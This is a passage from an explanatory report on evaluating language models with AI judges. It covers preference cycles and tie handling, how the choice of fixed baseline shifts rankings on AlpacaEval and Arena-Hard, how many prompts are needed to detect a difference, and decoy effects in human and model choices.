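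Almost everyone will rank a useless answer last, so real people's rankings are not random. Liu and colleagues extend their theorem to the Luce model, in which better answers are more likely to rank high. But in that model, a person's chance of ranking one answer above another follows the Bradley-Terry formula. A large enough panel would therefore almost always recover the correct order of any fixed set of answers of unequal quality, so cycles under this model come from asking too few people.

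### Cycles caused by noise

Suppose judges prefer A to B 52% of the time, B to C 52% and A to C 54%, as Bradley-Terry predicts. With 101 votes on each pair, the majorities have about an 18% chance of forming a cycle. With 1,001 votes on each pair, the chance falls to about 1.5%.

*Game Arena* (2026) shows the same effect in matches between eight AI models playing Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. The full data contained no cycles, but random samples of 1,000 games averaged about two cycles each. These were game results rather than judges' verdicts, but sampling error affects both in the same way.

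### Testing AI judges

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of AI judges. Xu and colleagues used 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each pair of answers, the judge gave a probability that one was better. They asked the judge twice with the answers in each order and averaged the four probabilities.

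They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and checked for each prompt whether the verdicts on three models were consistent. Ties make a large difference to how many inconsistencies this check finds. Three verdicts, each a win, a loss or a tie, can combine in 27 ways. *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, a study of students comparing their motives, classifies 14 of the 27 as intransitive, and only two of those are full cycles. The other 12 include cases where A beats B but C ties with both. Such verdicts are hardly irrational, because if C's quality lies between A's and B's, a judge may notice the gap between A and B but neither of the smaller gaps. The students' average violation rate, counting ties, was 4%.

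Xu and colleagues examined four groups of three models in detail. The table shows the share of prompts with any violation before and after they removed the tie band. Almost all the violations that remain after the removal are full cycles.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, any violation | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, any violation | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 0.25% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
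| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.25% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo's violation rate of 4 to 8% therefore consists mostly of inconsistent ties. It produced full cycles most often for the three closely matched models in the last row, on 23 of the 805 prompts.

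GPT-3.5-Turbo seems far less consistent, at 21 to 23%, but it produced full cycles at a similar rate to GPT-4-Turbo. It reversed at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of prompts when the answers swapped places, and averaging the two orders turned many of these reversals into ties. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, kept its remaining verdicts consistent. A judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle, so a low cycle rate is not evidence of good judgement.

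Position bias also explains most of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles. For the closely matched models, the judge gave the same three verdicts on 217 prompts regardless of the order in which it saw the answers, and only one of these prompts had a cycle. Of the other 588 prompts, 22 had a cycle. Asking the judge to reason step by step before choosing raised the number of prompts with stable verdicts from 217 to 301, but also raised the number of cycles from 23 to 47. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria instead left the number of cycles at 23.

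Counting cycles treats near misses and complete reversals alike. If a judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, then a 49% chance for A against C counts as a cycle, and so does a 0% chance. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how far each probability was from the one Bradley-Terry would predict from the other two pairs. The prediction uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of winning:

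predicted log-odds of A over B = log-odds of A over C − log-odds of B over C

They converted the result back into a probability and calculated its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the judge's actual probability. Jensen-Shannon divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and is zero when they match. Averaged over the three pairs and all prompts, it was between 0.11 and 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The divergence does not depend on the tie band, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's probabilities really were less coherent, even though they rarely formed full cycles.

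### Different rankings without a cycle

The cycles on individual prompts largely cancelled out when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all 805 prompts. None of the 1,140 possible groups of three among the 20 models formed a cycle. A cycle did appear when the researchers used a single verdict for each comparison, with the answers in random order, instead of balancing the order: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

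Even with balanced order, the choice of baseline strongly affected the rankings. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, and only four models kept the same rank every time. On average, 61% of the models held the same position in any two of these rankings.

With no cycles, this much disagreement between baselines means the win rates violated strong stochastic transitivity. The violation can be very small. Suppose A beats B on 51% of prompts, but A beats C on 60% and B beats C on 61%. There is no cycle, yet B ranks above A when C is the baseline. A and B are so close that a one-point difference is enough to reverse their order.

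A baseline can also create a gap between two evenly matched models. In the study, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each scored 50% when compared directly. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo scored 72% and GPT-4o scored 68%, whereas Bradley-Terry would predict equal scores.

The 20% figure probably overstates the problem. When two neighbouring models swap places, both ranks change, however small the difference between the models. Chance will also cause some swaps, since a win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points.

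### Newer judges

Both of these judges are from 2023, and current models are far more capable. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested four judges released in 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral Small 3.1. The judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 news articles, and the study counted only full cycles. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of the groups of three summaries formed cycles, while random choices would produce cycles in 25%.

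Yet between a third and a half of the articles had at least one cycle, and the share was two thirds when Llama judged fluency. Each article's eight summaries make 56 groups of three, so even if only 0.8% of groups are cyclic, there is almost one cycle for every two articles. The cycles were concentrated in a few articles. In the worst case, 17 of the 56 groups were cyclic, more than random choices would produce on average. Gupta and Kumar removed the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but the resulting rankings did not consistently agree better with human ones.

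Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *ELSPR*. With Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, 68% of answers belonged to a non-transitive group. To find these groups, they drew an arrow from each losing answer to the winner, or arrows in both directions for a tie, where the verdict changed with the order of the answers. Answers belong to the same group if each can reach the others by following arrows. If A beats B and C ties with both, all three are in one group, although there is no full cycle. The 68% therefore cannot be compared with the rates of full cycles found by Xu and colleagues or by Gupta and Kumar.

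Yu and colleagues also trained smaller judges on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts. When they removed the verdicts that caused non-transitive groups from the training data, the share of answers in such groups fell from 64% to 51%. The judges became more consistent, but their agreement with people rose by only 0.6%.

Other studies find that ties account for most violations. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites research from the same year that traced 85 to 90% of violations to ties and found that more capable judges were not always more consistent. The transitivity measure in *TrustJudge* (2025) counts inconsistent ties too, so a judge can score high on it without often preferring answers in circles. Cycle rates also differ widely between judges. In *Who can we trust?*, judges with lower estimated reliability tended to have more cycles, with a correlation of 0.90 between reliability and freedom from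 cycles.

### Human votes on AI models

Each vote on Chatbot Arena compares only two answers, so the site's data can show cycles in models' win rates but not in one visitor's preferences on a single prompt. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, examined seven sets of preference data, five of them from Chatbot Arena. They covered text, image and video generation, questions about images, and web search. Every set had a Condorcet winner but violated strong stochastic transitivity, and four contained a cycle. On questions about images, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the Condorcet winner, but Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

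These cycles are weak evidence of cyclic preferences, because Gharat and colleagues applied the conditions directly to the observed win rates. In one cycle of three image generators, the majorities were only 52%, 52% and 51%. For three of the seven datasets, the researchers required only one comparison between each pair of models, so a few votes could have decided some results.

Violations of the strong condition arise by chance even more easily. If B and C are equally good, A should beat them equally often, but in a limited sample A will do worse against C than against B about half the time. With several models in each dataset, some violations would be likely even if Bradley-Terry were exactly right.

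The image data still show how a violation can change a ranking. Model A beat model D 63% of the time and model C 60% of the time, while D beat C 52% of the time. With A as the baseline, C scores 40% and D scores 37%, so C ranks higher even though D won their direct comparison.

A much larger study, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), found a systematic pattern that sampling error cannot explain. It analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024, and compared each pair's direct results with those implied by matches against shared opponents. For models from different developers, the two agreed almost perfectly on average, but models from the same developer had more lopsided results than Bradley-Terry predicts. The log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted for two versions of the same model, 1.26 times for different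 sizes of one generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same developer.

Llama 3 70B, for instance, beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of non-tied votes, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. Bakshi and colleagues' explanation is that related models give similar answers, so voters compare them on the few details that differ and pick the better model more consistently. Answers from unrelated models differ in many ways, which leaves more room for personal taste. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same tendency.

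This pattern can make a baseline misleading without creating any cycles. Suppose A is 70 Elo points above B, an older version of the same model, and C is an unrelated model 10 points below B. If the log-odds between A and B are 1.37 times as large as their ratings imply, B scores 36.5% against A, while C scores 38.7%. With A as the baseline, C ranks above B, although B would beat C 51.4% of the time. A developer that uses its newest model as the baseline could therefore underrate its older models relative to competitors' models.

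Bakshi and colleagues also tested statistical models that can represent cycles and found that they predicted new votes almost no better than those that cannot. Stable cycles between whole AI models therefore seem to be rare in human votes, as they were in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts once Xu and colleagues balanced the order of the answers. Violations of the strong condition are much more common, but many are only a few percentage points, so they mainly affect the ranking of models that are already close.

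## How far do rankings move when the fixed baseline is changed?

Replacing a benchmark's baseline can change a model's published score by tens of percentage points. The models' ranking usually changes much less, but it can still change noticeably if the baseline is far stronger or weaker than most of the models tested.

### Why benchmarks use a single baseline

A pool of M models contains M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Comparing all 231 pairs of 22 models on 750 prompts requires 173,250 verdicts. Comparing 21 of the models with the 22nd as a baseline requires 15,750. Adding a 23rd model would require 750 more verdicts with a baseline and 16,500 more without one. At about $20 per pair, the original Arena-Hard's price for comparing one model with its baseline, evaluating the 22 models would cost about $420 with a baseline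 and $4,620 without one.

A fixed baseline also lets researchers compare a new model with published scores without retesting the older models, as long as the judge, prompts and baseline stay the same.

None of this shows that one baseline gives the right ranking. AlpacaEval's maintainers acknowledge that their original checks against human judgments do not settle this. In those checks, people and the AI judge both compared 22 models with the same baseline, so any distortion it caused could appear in both rankings. Later evidence is more reassuring, since AlpacaEval's length-corrected scores have a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, which has no fixed baseline. But the models in that comparison vary widely in quality, which makes them easy to rank.

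### How the defaults changed

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have each replaced their baseline once. The table takes its default baselines from *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), a software package that runs several such benchmarks, and adds AlpacaEval's original baseline.

| Benchmark | Default baseline |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (2023) | text-davinci-003 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (January 2024) | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 preview |
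| Arena-Hard v0.1 (2024) | GPT-4, March 2023 version |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (2025) | o3-mini for 500 difficult prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for 250 creative writing prompts |

AlpacaEval took its baseline, text-davinci-003, from the earlier AlpacaFarm project. That OpenAI model is older than ChatGPT, and stronger models soon clustered near the top of the scale. In results reproduced in *Reflection-Tuning* (2023), GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons, Claude 2 won 91.4% and ChatGPT won 89.4%. GPT-4's answers were also more than four times as long as the baseline's on average, so some of its wins may reflect the judge's preference for longer answers.

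On 3 January 2024, the maintainers switched the baseline to GPT-4 Turbo to make the benchmark harder and bring it closer to the state of the art. GPT-4's score fell sharply, to 23.6%, or 38.1% after the correction for length, on a May 2024 leaderboard reproduced in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024). The new baseline does not explain the whole fall, because the maintainers also made GPT-4 Turbo the judge, rewrote the judge's instructions and replaced its yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities.

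The change moved the part of the scale where small differences are easiest to see. GPT-4's odds were about 20 to 1 against text-davinci-003, and GPT-4 Turbo's were about 3.2 to 1 against GPT-4. If Bradley-Terry held exactly and the new judge made no difference, multiplying these odds would give GPT-4 Turbo a 98.5% win rate against text-davinci-003. GPT-4 Turbo would then lead GPT-4 by only 3.2 percentage points on the old scale, compared with 26.4 on the new one.

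Before Arena-Hard, Chiang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the baseline in a test with 350 prompts. Li and colleagues chose the stronger GPT-4 for Arena-Hard, but newer models overtook it too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* records results for 72 models on a scale from 0 to 1. o1-mini leads with 0.79, and the tenth model has 0.67.

Lushtaku and colleagues tested eight small open models on both versions of Arena-Hard with the same judge. Qwen3.5-9B scored 81% on the first version and 50% on the second, while Olmo-3-7B-Think fell from 53% to 15%. No two models swapped places, but some became impossible to tell apart. Tiny-Aya-Global led Apertus-8B by 20% to 13% on the first version, with confidence intervals that did not overlap, but both scored 2% on the second. The prompts changed along with the baselines, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

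Small models can be hard to tell apart on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares them with GPT-4 Turbo. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) left its AlpacaEval 2.0 results out of the main text because the win rates were too close together. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reported that all its win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were low, and used its own model from an earlier stage of training as the baseline instead. This made the differences easier to see, but the scores were no longer comparable with other results on the benchmark.

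### A test of 22 baselines

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured the effect of the baseline while holding the prompts and the judge fixed. They took 22 models' answers to the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0 and had each of five AI judges compare every pair of models on every prompt. The judges were DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The resulting 866,250 verdicts were enough to work out the ranking each judge would have given with any of the 22 models as the baseline.

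The researchers compared each of these rankings with the same judge's ranking from all pairs, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, as the baseline produced the ranking closest to the all-pairs ranking, with a tau of .957. Using o3, the strongest model in the pool, produced the least similar ranking, with a tau of .818. These values mean that the ranking with Gemma as the baseline ordered 5 of the 231 model pairs differently from the all-pairs ranking, while the one with o3 ordered 21 differently.

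The paper's detailed tables, one for each judge, give these results:

| Judge | Best baseline | τ with best baseline | τ with o3 | Average of 22 baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Gemma 3 27B | .957 | .818 | .901 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Four models tied | .948 | .662 | .884 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-4.5 | .957 | .766 | .873 |
| Qwen3 235B | GPT-4.5 | .965 | .801 | .902 |
| Qwen3 8B | o1 and o3-mini tied | .965 | .818 | .904 |

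A separate summary table in the same paper gives somewhat different values. For DeepSeek-V3, it lists .983 for the best baseline and .844 for the worst, though the gap between them is the same.

Using o3 as the baseline gave the lowest tau with all five judges. Very weak baselines also gave low values, so tau plotted against the baseline's own rank forms an upside-down U. The pattern is less regular among the weak baselines. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models according to DeepSeek-V3, had a tau of .827 with that judge but .922 with GPT-OSS 120B, which may have ranked it differently.

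An average tau of about .9 means that roughly 11 or 12 of the 231 pairs are out of order. Even this small number of swaps can change many models' ranks, as it did in Xu and colleagues' study.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on AlpacaEval's prompts with 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The best baselines, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, each left one of the 55 model pairs out of order. GPT-4 Turbo Preview, AlpacaEval's default, left six out of order, and the very weak Falcon 40B left 11. O3-mini, Arena-Hard's default for difficult prompts, was a better choice for its pool. When it was the baseline for all 750 prompts, six of 231 pairs were out of order.

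The all-pairs ranking reflects only a single judge's preferences. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, its tau with Chatbot Arena's September 2025 human ranking was .495, so about a quarter of the pairs were in the opposite order. Rankings built from a single baseline averaged .480. o3 was again the worst baseline, at .324, but some of the others changed places. Qwen3 235B, for example, was the third-worst baseline for reproducing the all-pairs ranking but the second-best for matching the human one. The evidence against using o3 as a baseline is therefore stronger than the evidence for using any particular mid-ranked model.

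### Why the strongest model made the worst baseline

When o3 was the baseline, it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Those prompts could not help rank the models, because they added nothing to any model's win rate. A very weak baseline causes the same problem, since every model beats it.

The loss is easy to calculate if there are no ties. Suppose a fraction k of the models beat the baseline on some prompt. Two models chosen at random then get different verdicts with probability of about

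2k(1 − k)

The share of model pairs in which one model beats the baseline and the other doesn't is highest, at 50%, when half of the models beat the baseline. If one model in ten beats it, the share falls to 18%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the corresponding figure in real data the baseline's informativeness. They take every pair of models on every prompt and count how often the two get different verdicts against the baseline. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness was 45.5% for o3, 50.9% for Llama 4 Maverick and 61.1% for o3-mini, the highest of the 22 baselines.

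These figures can exceed 50% because the judge used a five-point scale, on which a slight loss and a clear loss count as different verdicts. The scale also makes o3 look better than it is for an ordinary ranking, because a plain win rate treats all losses alike and so ignores some of the differences included in the 45.5%.

Informativeness explained about 59% of the variation in tau among the 22 baselines, so it is a useful guide, but choosing a baseline by informativeness alone would not have identified the best one. Gemma 3 27B, the best baseline, had only average informativeness (57.8%), while GPT-4.1 Mini had 60.5% and a tau of .905.

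### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose an evaluator has compared models A and B with the same baseline and wants to know whether A is better. A simple method is the sign test, which ignores prompts on which A and B got the same verdict and counts how often A did better on the rest. If A does better on 55% of these informative prompts, how many does the evaluator need to detect the difference?

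Don-Yehiya and colleagues allow a 5% risk of declaring A better when the two are equal, and require an 80% chance of detecting a real edge. The standard formula is

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 617

where 1.645 comes from the 5% risk, 0.842 from the 80% chance, and 0.05 is A's edge over an even split. With o3 as the baseline, only about 45% of prompts are informative, so the evaluator needs 617 / 0.45, or 1,372 prompts. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750.

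| Share of informative prompts on which A does better | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3-mini as baseline | Total with o3 as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Replacing o3 with o3-mini as the baseline reduces the number of prompts needed by about a quarter, but the benchmark is still too small to separate close competitors. With either baseline, 750 prompts are plenty to detect a 60% edge but too few to detect a 55% one.

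A test that also uses the size of each win needs somewhat fewer prompts. In the researchers' simulation, with average informativeness of 54%, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test needed 930 prompts to detect the smallest edge, compared with 1,143 for the sign test. Distinguishing two very similar models probably takes more prompts, because the calculation uses an average over all pairs, and similar models are likely to get the same verdict more often.

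### Blurred differences and favoured models

A baseline can distort a ranking by making models harder to tell apart, so that their order depends more on chance. It can also favour a particular model by exposing that model's weaknesses less than its rivals'.

Suppose that model A is better than model B, and that with unlimited prompts A would beat a strong baseline 10% of the time and B 8%. With 750 prompts, B still has roughly a 9% chance of scoring higher than A, if the sampling errors in their win rates are independent. With 7,500 prompts, that chance is close to zero. This baseline makes the difference harder to detect but does not favour either model.

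A baseline favours model B over model A if B scores higher against it even though judges prefer A in a direct comparison. This can happen only when strong stochastic transitivity fails. Adding prompts then makes it more certain that B will be wrongly ranked above A. A confidence interval can show that a baseline separates the models poorly, but not that it favours one of them.

The results for o3 may reflect both effects. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute them to blurring, and the informativeness results support that explanation. They also varied the number of prompts from 50 to 750 and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. The average single-baseline ranking improved with more prompts, and at about 600 it matched Chatbot Arena's almost as well as the all-pairs ranking did. Rankings that used o3 as the baseline still matched it far less well, even with all 750 prompts. The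 experiment cannot show whether 750 prompts were too few to overcome the blurring or whether using o3 as the baseline also favoured some models over others.

A judge that favors its own style can also shift all the scores or change the models' order. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and baseline. If it favors its own answers, every other model loses some wins, which lowers their scores but may not change their order. A model that writes like GPT-4 Turbo might lose fewer wins and move up. AlpacaEval's maintainers regard this as a smaller problem than length bias, and report that three judges from different developers ranked a subset of the models identically.

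### Does the baseline matter as much as the judge?

Researchers usually choose the judge more carefully than the baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared how much each choice affects agreement with the human ranking, measured by tau. When each judge compared all pairs, tau ranged from .333 for Qwen3 8B to .514 for GPT-OSS 120B, a difference of .181. According to the paper's summary table, the gap between the best and worst baselines ranged from .181 to .305 across judges. They conclude that the baseline matters about as much as the judge, and often more.

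The gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of options, so comparing this gap for 22 baselines and only five judges slightly overstates the baseline's effect. Standard deviations are less sensitive to the number of options. The correlations have a standard deviation of about .07 across the five judges and .04 to .07 across the 22 baselines, depending on the judge. By this measure, the baseline matters about as much as the judge or somewhat less, but it is still important enough to choose deliberately.

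The answer could also depend on the judges. When Li and colleagues kept GPT-4 as the baseline on the original Arena-Hard and changed only the judge, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena ranged from 70.5% with Llama 3 70B to 95.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are Spearman correlations for an older pool of 20 models, so they are not directly comparable with the tau values, but they suggest that a good baseline cannot make up for a poor judge.

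### Choosing a baseline

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding a shared baseline where possible. Their advice depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

- If there is a natural opponent, such as the existing method that a new one is meant to improve on, compare the models with that opponent and draw no conclusions about other pairs.
- If there is no natural opponent and there are at most three models, compare every pair. Three models form three pairs, so this costs no more than comparing all three with an outside baseline.
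- If there are four or more models but no need for a full ranking, compare only the pairs that matter and report those win rates.
- If a full ranking is necessary, use existing leaderboards to rule out the strongest and weakest models as baselines, check the chosen baseline's informativeness on a small sample, and report it with the results.

A check with only ten prompts and at least eight randomly chosen models produced estimates of the 22 baselines' informativeness that correlated at about .9 or higher with the full results. The best and worst models consistently ranked among the three least informative baselines.

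Using several baselines also helps, but less than avoiding a bad one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that adding randomly chosen baselines raised tau from .92 to 1, but this gain was smaller than the difference in tau between using o3 and using an average single baseline.

All this advice assumes that judges' preferences are reasonably transitive, but AI judges' preferences often aren't on individual prompts. The researchers reply that these inconsistencies largely average out over hundreds of prompts, leaving a ranking good enough for practical use. Xu and colleagues' results only partly support this, because averaging removed the preference cycles but not the baseline's effect on closely matched models.

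A good baseline also goes out of date. Which models are mid-ranked depends on the pool, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise choosing a stronger baseline as the models improve. AlpacaEval's default baseline dates from 2023, and in Lushtaku and colleagues' tests Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, beat it 78% of the time. Unless the maintainers also retest the older models, replacing the baseline makes old scores incomparable with new ones, as happened in January 2024. Retesting 22 older models on 750 prompts would take 16,500 new verdicts, less than a tenth of the number needed to compare every pair of models.

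## Can a third answer sway a judge's choice between two others?

In the earlier example, a copy of model X reversed the order of A and B through arithmetic alone, and every judge's preference between each pair of answers stayed the same. Psychologists have found that a third option can also change people's preference between the other two.

### Attraction and compromise

Suppose a shopper is choosing between two brands of beer. The first costs $1.80 for a six-pack and is rated 50 out of 100 for quality, and the second costs $2.60 and is rated 70. The shop then adds a third brand, which costs $3.00 and is also rated 70. Nobody has a reason to buy the third brand, because the second is just as good and 40 cents cheaper, but the third is still higher in quality than the first. The attraction effect occurs when adding the third brand leads more shoppers to choose the second over the first. The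 third brand is called the decoy, the second the target, and the first the competitor.

Now suppose the third brand costs $3.40 and has a rating of 90. It is a sensible choice for someone who cares most about quality, but it also makes the $2.60 brand the middle option in both price and quality. If people then choose the middle brand over the cheapest one more often, this is the compromise effect. *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* reports a gambling experiment in which participants chose clearly inferior decoys only 2% of the time and extreme options 27% of the time, but the inferior decoys influenced the choice between the other two gambles more than the extreme options did.

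Both effects violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The attraction effect can also violate a weaker condition called regularity, under which adding an option never makes people more likely to choose an existing one. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* explains that every violation of regularity also violates independence, but not the reverse. For example, if two options are each chosen 50% of the time and adding a third option reduces their shares to 45% and 40%, regularity holds because neither share rose. Independence still fails because the two shares are no longer equal, which is enough to change a ranking.

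### The original experiment

The beer example comes from *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982). In the study, 153 business students chose between options in six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. Each option was described by two attributes. Adding a decoy raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points on average, and one car's share rose from 44% to 66%. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points, perhaps because many of them repeated their earlier answers.

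The most effective decoys added 13 points. They extended the range of the attribute on which the target was weaker, as the $3.00 beer does by making $2.60 look less expensive. But extending the range further did not strengthen the effect, so the wider range cannot be the whole explanation. Huber and colleagues also suggested that people might compare the options two at a time and choose the one with the most wins. The decoy would then give the target an extra win, much as a copy of X gave B extra points in the Borda count.

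### The replication dispute

The effect became one of the best-known findings in consumer research, but two 2014 papers cast doubt on how widely it applies. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number, and none produced an attraction effect. In one, adding a diluted grape drink reduced the share of people who chose the normal grape drink over cherry from 53% to 39%, although the drop was not quite statistically significant.

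The researchers then varied only how they presented the options. A decoy raised the target's share from 14% to 28% when people read the chances of winning a gamble as percentages, but only from 24% to 26% when people saw the same chances as shaded parts of a wheel. For televisions, a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when picture quality was given as a number, but not when people saw a sample picture.

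In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce the effect and got a reliable effect in 11. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions reduced it substantially.

In *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson replied that these failures were unsurprising, because a decoy will have little influence if people care much more about something else or don't notice that it is inferior. He maintained that well-designed studies often find the effect, especially when price is one of the attributes. His reply reasonably defends the effect's existence, but it also implies that the effect depends on conditions that many real choices do not meet.

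Later evidence supports a real but variable effect. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 2,293 people on six consumer products after a journal had accepted their plan. They found a robust effect overall, but its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or bar graphs. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers, found that decoys reliably changed the target's share relative to the competitor's, which is the measure that matters for ranking two models, but only weakly increased the target's share of all choices.

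Outside the laboratory, the effect seems much smaller. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases at a British supermarket chain. They inferred which wines were available together from each shop's daily sales, and compared purchases of two similarly popular wines when one was clearly better than the average alternative. Preferences shifted by about 1% overall, and the size of the shift depended on shoppers' past experience with wine. The shops did not assign wines at random, so other differences between shops may have contributed.

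### AI models choosing job candidates

AI models can show the attraction effect too. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo to act as a recruiter and hire one person for each of six jobs. Every job required two equally important qualifications. For a nursing job, the candidates had these years of experience:

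| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 6 |
| Competitor | 6 | 3 |
| Decoy | 2 | 5 |

The decoy has less experience than the target in both areas, but more than the competitor in patient care. Valkanova and Yordanov measured how often each model chose the target with and without the decoy, and averaged the results over every order of the candidates.

Adding the decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the target for all six jobs, and GPT-4 for all but mechanical engineer. The average shift was larger for GPT-4, the more capable model. The paper plots most of these shifts without stating their size, but it describes one extreme case. For the nursing job, GPT-4 almost never chose the target when the competitor was listed before it, but almost always did once the decoy was added at the top of the list. Such extremes partly reflect the models' strong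 bias towards particular positions, so the averages are more informative.

A decoy inferior only to the target helped the target, one inferior only to the competitor helped the competitor, and one inferior to both had little effect. When one qualification was an academic degree, decoys worked best if they had the same degree as the target. GPT-4 showed no decoy effect in the engineering case until the decoy was given the target's degree. GPT-4 also showed signs of the compromise effect. For example, adding a candidate with 1 year of one kind of experience and 8 years of the other made the candidate with 3 and 6 years, respectively, more attractive.

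With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only when the two had the same gender, even though gender was irrelevant. GPT-4 showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

Valkanova and Yordanov also tried warning the models. They explained the effect, gave an example, and advised the models to compare candidates in pairs and ignore inferior ones. On average, the warning made no significant difference. But the models had to reply with a single letter and couldn't work through the comparisons first, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason before they answer.

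Valkanova and Yordanov report that an earlier paper, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), found the attraction effect in AI models' choices between products. All these models are now several generations old.

Evidence on newer models is less direct. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard product and a more expensive, better one. Some prompts suggested that the purchase was a treat or an upgrade, and others that it was routine. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the prompt suggested a treat or an upgrade. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned step by step were reliably less sensitive to these cues. The experiment shows that context still sways current models, but it didn't test decoys, because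 each choice had only two products.

### Where a decoy could affect an evaluation

Suppose a prompt asks for five facts. Answer A gives three of them in 100 words, and answer B gives all five in 300 words. Some judges will prefer A because it is short, and others will prefer B because it is complete. A third answer with four facts in 300 words is worse than B but more complete than A, so it could make judges more likely to choose B. If the third answer instead gives three facts in 150 words, it is worse than A but shorter than B, so it could make them more likely to choose A.

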